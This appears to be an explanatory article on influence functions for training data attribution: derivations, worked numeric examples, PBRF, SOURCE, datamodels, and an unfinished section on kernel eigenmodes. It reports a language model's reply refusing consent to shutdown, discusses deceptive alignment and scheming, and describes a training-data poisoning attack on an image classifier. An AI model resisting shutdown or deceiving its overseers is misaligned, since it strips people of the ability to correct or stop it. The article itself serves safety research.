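# Influence functions for tracing model predictions to training data, and their link to kernel eigenmodes

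## What influence functions compute and why AI safety researchers use them

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. In machine learning, they are a method of training data attribution. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a test input and a training set and returns a score for each training example, representing that example's contribution to the model's output on the test input. Influence functions compute these scores from derivatives of the trained model, without retraining it.

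AI safety researchers use influence functions because the same output can have very different origins. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, examines a dialogue in which a user announces the end of an experiment and asks a language model to consent to being shut down. The reply includes the sentence "I do not consent to being shut down" and says the model wants to go on existing and learning. Someone overseeing such a model would want to know whether it had spliced together passages about machines pleading for their lives or learned something more general about agents that want to continue existing. A mostly copied reply reveals little about how the model behaves elsewhere, whereas a general pattern could appear in situations that no training passage resembles.

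Collecting more of a model's replies does not show how it produced them because, as Grosse and colleagues point out, any particular output is compatible with everything from memorisation to creative problem solving. In an extreme case, the model could be deceptively aligned, giving the answers its users associate with a harmless system while not sharing their values. Grosse and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2023 but hard to rule out. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computation from the bottom up, and researchers have mostly applied it to small and simplified networks. Influence functions instead start with the model's behaviour and trace it back to the training examples that made it more or less likely.

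### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. The symbol θ stands for all of them together. The loss L(z, θ) is a number that measures how badly the network does on example z when its parameters are θ. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text that actually occurs. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the n training examples small:

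J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. At a minimum of J, the gradient of J is zero. The gradients of the individual examples usually are not zero there, but they cancel. An example with a nonzero gradient would have a lower loss at slightly different parameters.

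The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of J. It describes curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. A step along one of its eigenvectors changes the gradient only along that same direction, at a rate given by the matching eigenvalue. The average loss rises steeply on either side of the minimum in directions with large eigenvalues. Directions with small eigenvalues are nearly flat, so the parameters can move far along them before the training loss changes much.

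### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has reached a minimum θ̂ of the objective J(θ). Giving one example z extra weight ε changes the objective to J(θ) + εL(z, θ), whose minimum we call θ(ε). If z is already in the data, setting ε to 1/n amounts to adding a second copy of it, and setting ε to −1/n amounts to deleting it.

At the new minimum the gradient of the new objective is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

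This holds for every small ε, so the left-hand side does not change as ε changes, and its derivative with respect to ε is zero too. By the chain rule, the first term contributes H multiplied by dθ/dε. The second contributes ∇L(z), plus a further piece that carries a factor of ε and therefore vanishes at ε = 0. What remains is

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0

and multiplying through by the inverse of the Hessian gives the rate at which the parameters move:

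dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

A list of billions of parameter changes is hard to interpret, so researchers choose some measurable quantity φ that depends on the parameters. For the shutdown dialogue, φ is the log-probability of the reply given the user's message. The prompt and reply together form the query. One more use of the chain rule gives the influence of z on φ:

I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The raised T means the two lists are combined by a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The predicted change in φ is ε times I(z).

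The vector −∇L(z) is the direction in which extra weight on z pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian turns that push into a displacement by dividing the push's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. For example, a push of size 1 along each of two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, moves the parameters by 0.1 along the first and by 10 along the second. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which brought the method into deep learning, describes the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. An example has more influence when it pushes in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrain. The last factor, ∇φ, measures how much the displacement matters for the query.

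Here, a positive score means that φ rises when the training example gets more weight. If φ is the log-probability of an output, the example made that output more likely. If φ is the loss on a test example, a positive score means the training example made the model worse on that test example, which is how Zhu and Cangelosi explain the sign. Some papers use the opposite sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines the score as minus the derivative of the loss, so training examples with positive scores support the prediction.

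The derivation also requires three assumptions. Training must have converged, so that the gradient of J starts at zero. The minimum must be unique, so that "the new minimum" refers to one set of parameters. The Hessian must be invertible, which means none of its eigenvalues can be zero, because the formula divides by each of them. Koh and Liang satisfy these conditions by assuming that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point.

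When the Hessian is singular or has negative eigenvalues, the usual fix is damping, which adds a positive constant λ to every eigenvalue and so replaces H⁻¹ with (H + λI)⁻¹. The constant must be large enough to make all the eigenvalues positive. In the example with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, damping of 0.1 halves the displacement along the flat direction, from 10 to 5, but reduces the other only from 0.1 to 0.099. Damping is therefore a modelling choice as well as a numerical fix, because it limits influence along directions that the data constrain only weakly. Large neural networks generally violate the assumptions, and what the scores estimate in that case is a separate question.

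### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the model is a single parameter θ, and the loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is smallest when θ is the mean, 3. The gradient of the loss on z is θ − z, and the second derivative is 1 for every example, so H = 1.

For the number 6, the gradient at the minimum is 3 − 6 = −3. If φ is the mean itself, then ∇φ = 1 and the influence of 6 is −(1)(1)(−3) = 3. Removing 6 corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the predicted change in the mean is −1, from 3 to 2. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the actual change is −1.5.

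If n numbers have mean m, deleting one of them, z, changes the mean by exactly (m − z)/(n − 1), while the influence formula estimates the change as (m − z)/n. The true change is 50% larger than the estimate when n is 3, about 1% larger when n is 100, and less than 0.002% larger when n is 55,000, the size of one dataset in Koh and Liang's experiments.

Solving the reweighted problem exactly gives a shift of ε(z − m)/(1 + ε), but the influence function keeps only ε(z − m). The error comes from the missing denominator, which accounts for the curvature that z adds to the objective, or takes away when it is removed. Without it, the formula gives equal and opposite shifts for adding and removing a point, though the true shifts differ in size. By the formula, adding a second 6 should raise the mean by 1, but the true increase is 0.75.

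The error can be larger for another choice of φ. Let φ be the loss on a test value of 5, which is ½(3 − 5)² = 2 at the trained model. Its gradient is −2, so the influence of 6 on this loss is −(−2)(1)(−3) = −6. The negative sign means that giving 6 more weight lowers the loss on 5. Removing 6 is predicted to raise the loss by 2. The actual rise is 4.125, because the mean moves further than predicted and the loss curves upwards as the mean moves away from 5. A first-order estimate ignores both effects. It still gets the direction right, which is often what a researcher needs to find the examples that matter.

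### From robust statistics to deep learning

The mathematics is about half a century old and was first used to deal with errors in data. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected reports of "gross errors" in real datasets, such as misread instruments and misplaced decimal points, and concluded that 5–10% wrong values were the rule rather than the exception. Such errors can badly distort the arithmetic mean. In the example above, a number's influence on the mean is its distance from the mean, which has no upper limit. If someone wrote 60 instead of 6 by mistake, the mean would jump from 3 to 21. Robust statistics looked for estimators that limit how much any one observation can matter. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, supplied a tool for this, which the abstract describes as essentially the first derivative of an estimator, and used it to study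 how estimators respond to small departures from the assumed model.

A second line of work came from regression, the fitting of a linear formula to data. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed deleting each data point in turn and measuring how far the fitted coefficients move, on a scale set by their confidence region. This seems to require one new regression per data point, but for least squares there is an exact shortcut that uses only the original fit. Let X be the matrix of inputs, x the inputs of the deleted point, r its residual (the observed value minus the fitted one) and v = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. Then the coefficients move by

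−(XᵀX)⁻¹x r / (1 − v)

The influence function gives the same expression without the division by 1 − v. In a model that consists only of a mean, v equals 1/n, so dividing by 1 − v gives the factor of n/(n − 1) from the three-number example. The influence function's error in linear regression therefore has a closed form, and the error is largest for the unusual points that an analyst most wants to catch.

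Cook's first illustration used employment figures and six economic variables for 1947 to 1962. The largest residual, after adjusting for its standard error, was for 1956, but removing 1951 would change the fit most. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. An example can strongly influence a model and still fit it fairly well, because it has pulled the fit towards itself. Cook (1986) credited the influence curve with helping to build robust estimators, but suspected that it might hinder more than help in diagnosing individual cases.

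Koh and Liang applied the idea to modern machine learning. They took the general formula for reweighting an example from Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). The formula was hard to use on large models because the Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. Koh and Liang showed how to approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient without writing out the Hessian, and then tested what the scores could be used for.

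In one test of influence functions, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model, a simple classifier, to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, using about 20,000 patients with 127 recorded features. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the resulting model misclassified many of the children in the test set. Inspecting the coefficients did not expose the problem, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence scores for a randomly chosen child whom the model misclassified did expose it, because the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example. This is a favourable case, since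 they had planted the cause and the model was small, but safety researchers would like to make the same kind of diagnosis of a language model.

Knowing which training data a prediction depends on is useful to an attacker as well as to an overseer. Koh and Liang used influence functions to design an attack on an image classifier that sorted dogs from fish and had only its top layer open to training. For each of the 591 test images that the classifier had originally got right, they tried to flip the prediction by making changes to the training images that were invisible to the eye. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 57% of the test images, and altering ten flipped it for all but one.

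### Checking the scores, and a cheaper alternative

The most direct way to check an influence score is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one example, training again, and measuring the change in φ. Rohit and Laird (2024), in *Importance of training data points*, describe it as the common standard for measuring the importance of a single example, but say it takes too much compute to run over a whole modern dataset. It is practical for small models. Koh and Liang tested a logistic regression model that classified handwritten digits, and found that predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely for the 500 most influential of 55,000 training images. They also tested a small convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, with 2,616 parameters. It had not converged, and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping of 0.01. The correlation between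 predicted and actual changes over the 100 most influential images was 0.86. For this comparison they continued training from the existing parameters after deleting each image, which is a less demanding test than retraining from scratch.

Deleting one example at a time reveals little about groups, and Koh and Liang left the effect of whole subpopulations as an open question. The linear datamodelling score tests attribution methods on groups of examples. A researcher draws many random subsets of the training data, trains a new model on each, and records φ for every model. The attribution method predicts φ for each subset by summing the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values, usually averaged over many queries. A score of 1 means the method always ranks the subsets correctly, and a score near 0 means its ranking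 is no better than chance.

The linear datamodelling score measures only whether the predictions are in the right order, so it can be perfect even when their sizes are wrong. In the three-number example, the influences of 1, 2 and 6 on the mean are −2, −1 and 3. For the three subsets of two numbers, the summed scores are −3 for {1, 2}, 1 for {1, 6} and 2 for {2, 6}, and the actual means are 1.5, 3.5 and 4. The order is identical, so the score is a perfect 1, even though every leave-one-out prediction was too small by a third. The right order is enough for someone who wants a list of training documents to read, but someone who plans to delete documents and needs to know how far the behaviour will shift also needs the right sizes.

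The inverse Hessian is the hardest part of the formula to compute. Without it, the formula reduces to gradient similarity, which is the dot product of two examples' gradients, or the cosine if their lengths are ignored. If the gradients of a training example and a query point the same way, a small training step on one lowers the loss on the other. But gradient similarity doesn't account for the loss curving more in some directions in parameter space than in others. Koh and Liang tried it on a classifier that told handwritten ones from sevens. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image was scored as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful. The full calculation showed that many of the harmful images shared the test image's label. Gradient similarity missed this because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images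 is never negative either, and the sign of the score depended only on the labels. Grosse's team saw a similar gap on larger networks. According to a talk on their work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, both of the approximations to the inverse Hessian that they tested were much more accurate than ignoring it, judged against a modified form of retraining.

### What safety researchers hope to learn

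AI safety researchers hope to explain a worrying output by tracing it to its sources. The speaker suggests that if a language model solves a hard programming problem and a search of its entire training set finds nothing similar, the model is probably doing something more creative than recall. For the shutdown dialogue, the search did find passages that a reader can connect with the reply. The speaker cares about such replies because, although a sentence about avoiding shutdown does no harm by itself, the model goes on to reason from it, and a later step in that reasoning might involve actions.

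The speaker worries most about fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. If a model ever began to scheme against its developers, the speaker argues, the likely cause would be an unintended consequence of the fine-tuning objective. It would then be critical to know which part of fine-tuning had which effect. Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions only to models that had not yet been fine-tuned, and they could search only a fraction of the training text.

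The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes a broader version of this problem in its Alignment Project research agenda. On the agenda's *Learning Theory* page, AISI lists an established problem in training dynamics: given a model of how training unfolds, "can we predict the sensitivities of model weights to training data?" It hopes that such predictions could help prevent adversarial behaviour or collusion in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own actions. The derivative dθ/dε is one such sensitivity, but it describes a finished model at a minimum of the loss on a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning the data change as the model improves, and AISI lists extending existing theories to that setting among the questions on which it knows of no prior work.

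## What the scores estimate in a neural network

The influence formula assumes that training has reached the only minimum of the loss, and deep networks generally don't meet this condition. The formula still produces scores for them, but it is less clear what those scores estimate.

### Why the classical assumptions fail

A deep network often has more parameters than training examples, and many parameter settings then fit the data equally well. Around such a solution the loss is flat in some directions, so the Hessian has eigenvalues of zero. The solution gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. For example, if a quadratic loss has a line of minima, gradient descent stops at the point on the line closest to its starting point. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) use this case to explain why influence functions poorly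 predict the result of training from scratch. The formula describes a small move away from the current solution, whereas a new run may reach a different one.

Training also usually stops before it reaches a minimum, either to save compute or to avoid overfitting. At that point the loss may curve downwards in some directions, which gives the Hessian negative eigenvalues. The gradient of the average loss is also not zero, so continuing to train without an example mixes the effect of removing it with the effect of training for longer. In the earlier example of fitting a mean to 1, 2 and 6, suppose training stops with θ at 2 instead of 3. If training continues without the 6, θ falls by 0.5 to 1.5. With all three numbers, θ would have risen to 3, so removing the 6 makes a difference of 1.5.

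Training also involves randomness in the starting parameters and the order of the batches, so two runs on identical data generally give different models. If a model retrained without an example differs from the original, the cause may be the missing example or chance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes training as drawing one sample from a distribution of possible models, where the data determine the distribution.

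### Five parts of the disagreement with retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2020 that influence scores for neural networks often fail to predict the result of retraining, and concluded that the scores were fragile. Bae and colleagues wanted to know where the disagreement comes from. They trained a network, picked 20 training examples at random and, for each one, computed a chain of six models. The chain starts with leave-one-out retraining from scratch and ends with the influence estimate, and each model differs from the previous one in a single respect. The distances between neighbouring models give five parts:

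- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random parameters and continuing from the trained ones, in both cases without the example.
- The proximity gap comes from adding a penalty for moving far from the trained parameters. Damping in the influence formula has the same effect as this penalty.
- The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with an objective that the trained parameters already minimise, so that extra training no longer moves them by itself.
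- The linearisation error comes from treating the network as linear in its parameters and the loss as quadratic in the network's outputs.
- The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product only approximately.

Each size below is the average distance between neighbouring models' outputs on the training data. The sizes can be compared only within a row, because different models have outputs on different scales.

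| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer and diabetes data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Network with two hidden layers, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20 image classifier, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
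| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

For the image networks, almost all of the disagreement comes from the warm start, the proximity penalty and the lack of convergence. The transformer, the model most like today's language models, has larger linearisation and solver errors, at about 5% of the row's total. The parts can partly cancel, so their sum is only an upper limit on the full disagreement.

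Bae and colleagues also varied the conditions on a small network trained on handwritten digits. Making the network wider reduced the linearisation error, and a stronger penalty on large parameters reduced the overall disagreement. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing a larger share of the training data sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap, so the scores may be less reliable for predicting the effect of deleting many documents at once.

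### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are good estimates of a quantity they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which differs from the result of leave-one-out retraining. They therefore call the warm start, proximity and non-convergence "gaps" rather than mistakes in the calculation.

Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped, and f(θ, x) the network's output on input x. If example z gets extra weight ε, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

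(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

As before, ε = −1/n corresponds to deleting z. In the first term, Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence. It measures how far a new output y has moved from the old output yˢ:

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

Dᵢ is the change in the loss on example i, minus the change that the slope at the old output would predict. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as the common losses are, Dᵢ is never negative, and it is zero when the output has not changed. For the squared error ½(y − t)², Dᵢ equals ½(y − yˢ)², which does not depend on the correct answer t. The first term therefore penalizes departures from the network's earlier predictions, whether or not those predictions were right.

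The second term, with ε negative, favors a high loss on z. The third keeps the parameters close to θˢ. Together, the terms describe a counterfactual in which the finished model is made worse on z while its parameters and its predictions on the training data change as little as possible. Grosse and colleagues adopted the same target when they applied influence functions to language models.

The trained parameters θˢ minimise this objective at ε = 0 even if training stopped early, so the derivation of the influence formula goes through again. The only change is to the curvature. At θˢ, the second derivative of the divergence term is

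G = (1/n) Σ JᵢᵀHᵢJᵢ

where Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and Hᵢ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. G is called the Gauss–Newton Hessian. The full Hessian also contains a term for the curvature of the network itself, but here that term carries a factor of the slope of Dᵢ, which is zero at θˢ. The result is

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ)

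G has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the outputs, so any positive damping λ makes G + λI invertible. Researchers were already using G in place of H for convenience. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the formula with G gives the exact influence for the PBRF, rather than only approximating the classical influence. Only the rate of change is exact, so the predicted effect of a full deletion still has the error of a first-order approximation. In the example where training stopped at θ = 2, with no damping, deleting the 6 lowers the PBRF's θ by 2, while the formula predicts a drop of 1.33.

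Bae and colleagues tested which counterfactual the scores match best by comparing predicted and actual changes in test loss on several networks trained on handwritten digits. For AlexNet, an image classifier, the correlation was −0.16 with retraining from scratch, 0.51 with continued training from the trained parameters and 0.99 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. The match with the PBRF was weaker for LeNet, a smaller classifier, with a rank correlation of only 0.52.

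They also continued training twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference, which cancels the effect of training for longer. Over four datasets, this difference had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.92 with influence scores, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for continued training without the correction. A good part of the apparent failure therefore came from the comparison itself.

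### Does a score have to predict retraining?

A natural objection is that scores which don't approximate retraining can't measure what an example contributed, because that would require comparing the model with one that never saw the example. The PBRF instead describes a model that learned from the example and then partly unlearned it. An example could have changed the network's course early in training and left almost no trace in the final gradients.

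An extreme case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose only one training example depends on a certain parameter θ, that its loss is ½(θ − z)², and that θ starts at 0. Training moves θ to z, where the gradient is zero. The influence formula multiplies by that gradient, so the example's score is zero, and the PBRF also leaves θ at z. But if the model had been trained without this example, θ would have stayed at 0.

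Bae and colleagues reply that most uses of influence functions do not need exact leave-one-out predictions. They assigned random labels to 10% of the images in a small set of handwritten digits and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the PBRF ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions gave similar results. This is useful for cleaning data but fairly weak evidence for attribution, because an image can stand out as unusual without having caused any particular output.

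The objection is more serious for some uses of the scores than for others. Someone deciding which documents to leave out of the next training run needs to know what retraining would do. To understand an existing model, it may be enough to know which examples its current behaviour is most sensitive to. The difficulty arises when people compute this sensitivity and report it as the effect of retraining. Two later lines of work try to bring the scores closer to the effect of retraining, one by following the training run and the other by predicting a distribution of models.

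### SOURCE and the course of training

Unrolled differentiation drops the assumption that training ends at a minimum. It treats training as a long sequence of update steps and asks how the final parameters would change if z had counted slightly more each time it appeared. Let z have weight 1 + ε in every batch, and let r be the derivative of the current parameters with respect to ε. At each step, r changes in two ways:

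r ← (I − ηH)r − (η/B)∇L(z, θ), where the second term applies only if z is in the batch

Here η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and H is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. Each appearance of z adds a term to r, and later steps shrink that term along directions in which the loss curves upwards. The final r therefore depends on when z appeared and how long training lasted.

The standard way of computing this derivative requires storing the parameters from every step. According to Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling had 300,000 parameters. Their alternative, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient and average Hessian stay constant within each one. The sum over all the steps in a segment then has a closed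 form. Along a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps multiplies the gradient by

(1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ

For large σ this is close to 1/σ, as in the undamped influence formula. For small σ it levels off at ηK, because the parameters can move only a limited distance during training. The curve resembles 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), so a single segment gives roughly the damped influence formula, with the damping set by the amount of training. In kernel terms, training time determines how strongly each eigenmode is weighted. With η = 0.1 and K = 100, λ is 0.1. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, SOURCE gives a displacement of 6.3 along the flatter direction, fairly close to the damped formula's 5.

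Each later segment multiplies the parameter change carried over from earlier segments by exp(−ηKσ), which is close to zero where the curvature is high. The effects of earlier training therefore fade in high-curvature directions and persist in flat ones. This lets SOURCE estimate how much an example from one stage of training still matters after a second stage on a different dataset. The ordinary influence formula cannot do this, because it treats the two datasets as one and assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both.

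Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models ranging from 560,000 parameters to a version of GPT-2 with 120 million. They used six saved checkpoints and three segments in most experiments, which makes the method require about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same approximation to the Hessian. To compute linear datamodelling scores, they drew 100 random subsets of the training data and retrained between 5 and 100 times on each. SOURCE scored higher than influence functions and the other methods on every task when each method used a single trained model. When they averaged over ten models, it scored highest on every task except image classification on CIFAR-10.

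SOURCE's advantage was clearer where the classical assumptions fail most obviously. On networks trained for only three epochs, SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, a simpler method that adds up gradient products over checkpoints. SOURCE also did well on models trained on two datasets in sequence. These results come from the method's developers, not from independent retraining tests. But they answer part of the objection, because the scores were compared with the results of retraining from scratch on less data.

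When the subsets left out just one training example, the correlations fell sharply for every method, including SOURCE. Unrolling also fails when only one example's loss depends on the parameter θ. With enough training, any positive weight on that example still takes θ to z, so the exact derivative tends to zero. Removing the example leaves θ at 0, and a first-order derivative does not capture that jump.

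### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is "just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset barely shifts the distribution of trained models, while the random seed can change an individual model a great deal. A method could therefore predict the shift correctly and still correlate poorly with a single retrained model. Distinguishing the distributions with and without the example would take many retraining runs. This noise may explain some of the warm-start gap in the 2022 experiments, which used one retraining run for each deleted example. It can't explain all of the disagreement, since the proximity and non-convergence gaps come from changes to the objective.

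Their alternative, distributional training data attribution, aims to predict how removing an example changes the distribution of a measured quantity over training runs. The change can be measured in the mean, in the variance or as a distance between the two distributions, and these measures can rank different examples as most influential. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions much more spread out, so it had the larger effect on the distribution. A method that measures only changes in the average would rank the neighbour too low.

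The same paper proves that unrolled differentiation leads back to the influence formula if training goes on long enough. The update for r given above shows why. Example z appears in a batch B/n times on average, so each step adds an average push of −(η/n)∇L(z). If r has settled down, this push must balance the shrinkage ηHr, which means Hr = −(1/n)∇L(z). Where H is invertible, r is the influence formula for a weight change of 1/n. The theorem makes this precise under six assumptions:

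- The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of z's loss are bounded and do not change abruptly as the parameters move.
- The learning rate shrinks over time, slowly enough that its sum is infinite but quickly enough that the sum of its squares is finite.
- The parameters and the response r remain bounded.
- At every local minimum, the gradient of z's loss has no component along the flat directions.
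- The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minima stay above some fixed positive number.
- Close to the minima, gradient descent with very small steps converges quickly enough, and does so uniformly across starting points.

The run must also end at a local minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, the authors expect r to diverge. None of these conditions requires the loss to be convex or have a single minimum, which is the main advance over the classical derivation.

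The theorem does not determine the part of r that lies in flat directions, because H multiplies that part by zero and the balance holds whatever its value. This part depends on the history of the run and may never settle. The influence formula, with a pseudoinverse in place of the inverse, leaves it out. For generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, the missing part is zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also checked a neural network trained to predict the strength of concrete. The correlation between unrolled and influence-function predictions rose to about 90% late in training. The gradient of the measured quantity had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so the missing part would hardly affect the prediction.

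A second theorem gives a similar result without following the training steps. It models the trained parameters as a sample from a Boltzmann distribution, in which low-loss parameters are more likely, and takes the limit as the randomness goes to zero. In this limit, shifting each sample by the influence formula is the best small correction for reweighting an example, provided that the example's loss is the same at all global minima and some technical conditions hold.

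These results improve on the classical justification, but they don't cover every use of influence functions. The first theorem describes the end of a very long training run with a decaying learning rate, and training often stops well before that. Its fifth assumption also excludes a loss with nonzero curvatures arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem gives the undamped formula with the full Hessian, whereas researchers usually add damping and use the Gauss–Newton version. For a model stopped early, the PBRF and SOURCE still explain more directly what the scores mean.

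### Average effects over random training sets

An example's effect also depends on which other examples are in the training set. Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, deal with this by averaging over training sets. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its subset. Ilyas and colleagues trained around a million models and found that the linear predictions were surprisingly accurate.

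*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) explains what the regression weights mean. Suppose a subset includes each example independently with probability p, and let F be the output of a model trained on that subset, averaged over random seeds. Harmonic analysis writes F as a constant, plus a term for each single example, each pair, each triple and so on, constructed so that the terms are uncorrelated. The best linear fit keeps the constant and the single-example terms, and its mean squared error is the sum of the variances of the other terms. Without regularisation, the weight on an example is exactly the average change in F from including that example, over random choices of the other examples.

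Suppose a classifier gets a test image right only if at least two of three related training images are present. When all three are present, removing any one doesn't change the prediction, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. If each image is instead included with probability 0.9, adding a particular one changes the prediction when exactly one of the other two is present. This happens 18% of the time, so the image's datamodel weight, which averages its effect over these random subsets, is 0.18.

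Summing individual effects can still underestimate the effect of removing a group. Removing one of these images from a random subset that may contain it lowers the chance of a correct answer by 0.162 on average, so the sum for all three is 0.486. Removing all three lowers the chance from 0.972 to 0, which is twice that sum. Saunshi and colleagues prove that for larger groups of this kind, the shortfall can grow exponentially with the size of the group. In a smoothed version of the example, the shortfall disappears if we measure the log-odds of the correct answer instead of its probability, because log-odds do not level off near certainty. This may be one reason datamodels work well, since Ilyas and colleagues fitted them to a similar quantity.

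Saunshi and colleagues also estimated how good the linear fit is for 1,000 test examples. For almost half of them, the unexplained part was less than 10% of the average squared output. The fit was worst for examples near the decision boundary, partly because the average squared output includes the constant term. An example that every model classifies confidently can therefore score well even if no individual training example explains much.

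The analysis treats training as a black box and uses no gradients, so it does not show that influence functions recover these averages. It does clarify what the linear datamodelling score measures. When SOURCE or an influence function scores well on random halves of the data, it has correctly ranked the combined average effects of groups of examples, but it may still poorly predict the effect of deleting a single example from the full dataset.

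### Which counterfactual each method targets

| Question | Method that targets it |
|---|---|
| How would the unique minimum of the loss move if one example had slightly more weight? | Classical influence function |
| What would the model be like if training had started again without the example? | Leave-one-out retraining |
| How would the finished model change if it had to do worse on the example but keep its other predictions and its parameters nearly fixed? | PBRF, estimated by influence functions with damping and the Gauss–Newton Hessian |
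| How would the end of this training run change if the example had counted slightly more, or only in one stage? | Unrolled differentiation, with SOURCE as a cheaper approximation to its average over batch orders |
| How would the distribution of trained models over random seeds change without the example? | Distributional attribution, using unrolled differentiation or influence functions |
| How much difference does the example make on average, over random choices of the other training data? | Datamodels |

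## Influence written in kernel eigenmodes

The damped influence score can also be written in terms of comparisons between data points instead of directions in parameter space. This form splits the score into patterns over the dataset and is the basis for claims that influence functions are related to the features a network has learned.

### Kernels and the neural tangent kernel

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring how similar they are. The kernels in this section describe each input by a list of features and take the dot product of two such lists. For n training inputs, the kernel matrix K has n rows and n columns, with k(xᵢ, xⱼ) in row i and column j. Kernel ridge regression makes predictions directly from these similarities:

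f(x) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y

Here k(x, X) is the row of similarities between x and the training inputs, y is the list of training targets, and λ > 0 is the ridge penalty, which shrinks the predictions towards zero.

The neural tangent kernel uses a network's gradients as the features. Suppose for now that the network has a single output f(x), and let g(x) be the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters. Then

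k(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀg(x′)

A small change to the parameters along g(x′) raises the output at x′ and changes the output at x in proportion to k(x, x′). The kernel therefore measures how much learning about one input affects the output at another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in 2018 to study very wide networks. As the width goes to infinity, the kernel stops changing during training, and training the network on squared error becomes equivalent to kernel regression. In a network of ordinary width, the kernel changes as the parameters change, so it depends on when the gradients are computed. Here, the empirical neural tangent kernel means the one computed from the trained network's gradients, but some of the results below use the kernel at the start of training or its infinite-width limit.

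An eigenvector u of K assigns a number to each of the n training points, so it is a pattern over the data. For photographs of cats and dogs, one eigenvector might be positive on the cats and negative on the dogs. Its eigenvalue σ measures how strongly the network's gradients vary along that pattern. An eigenvector and its eigenvalue make up a kernel eigenmode.

### From parameters to data points

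Near its trained parameters θ̂, a network is roughly linear:

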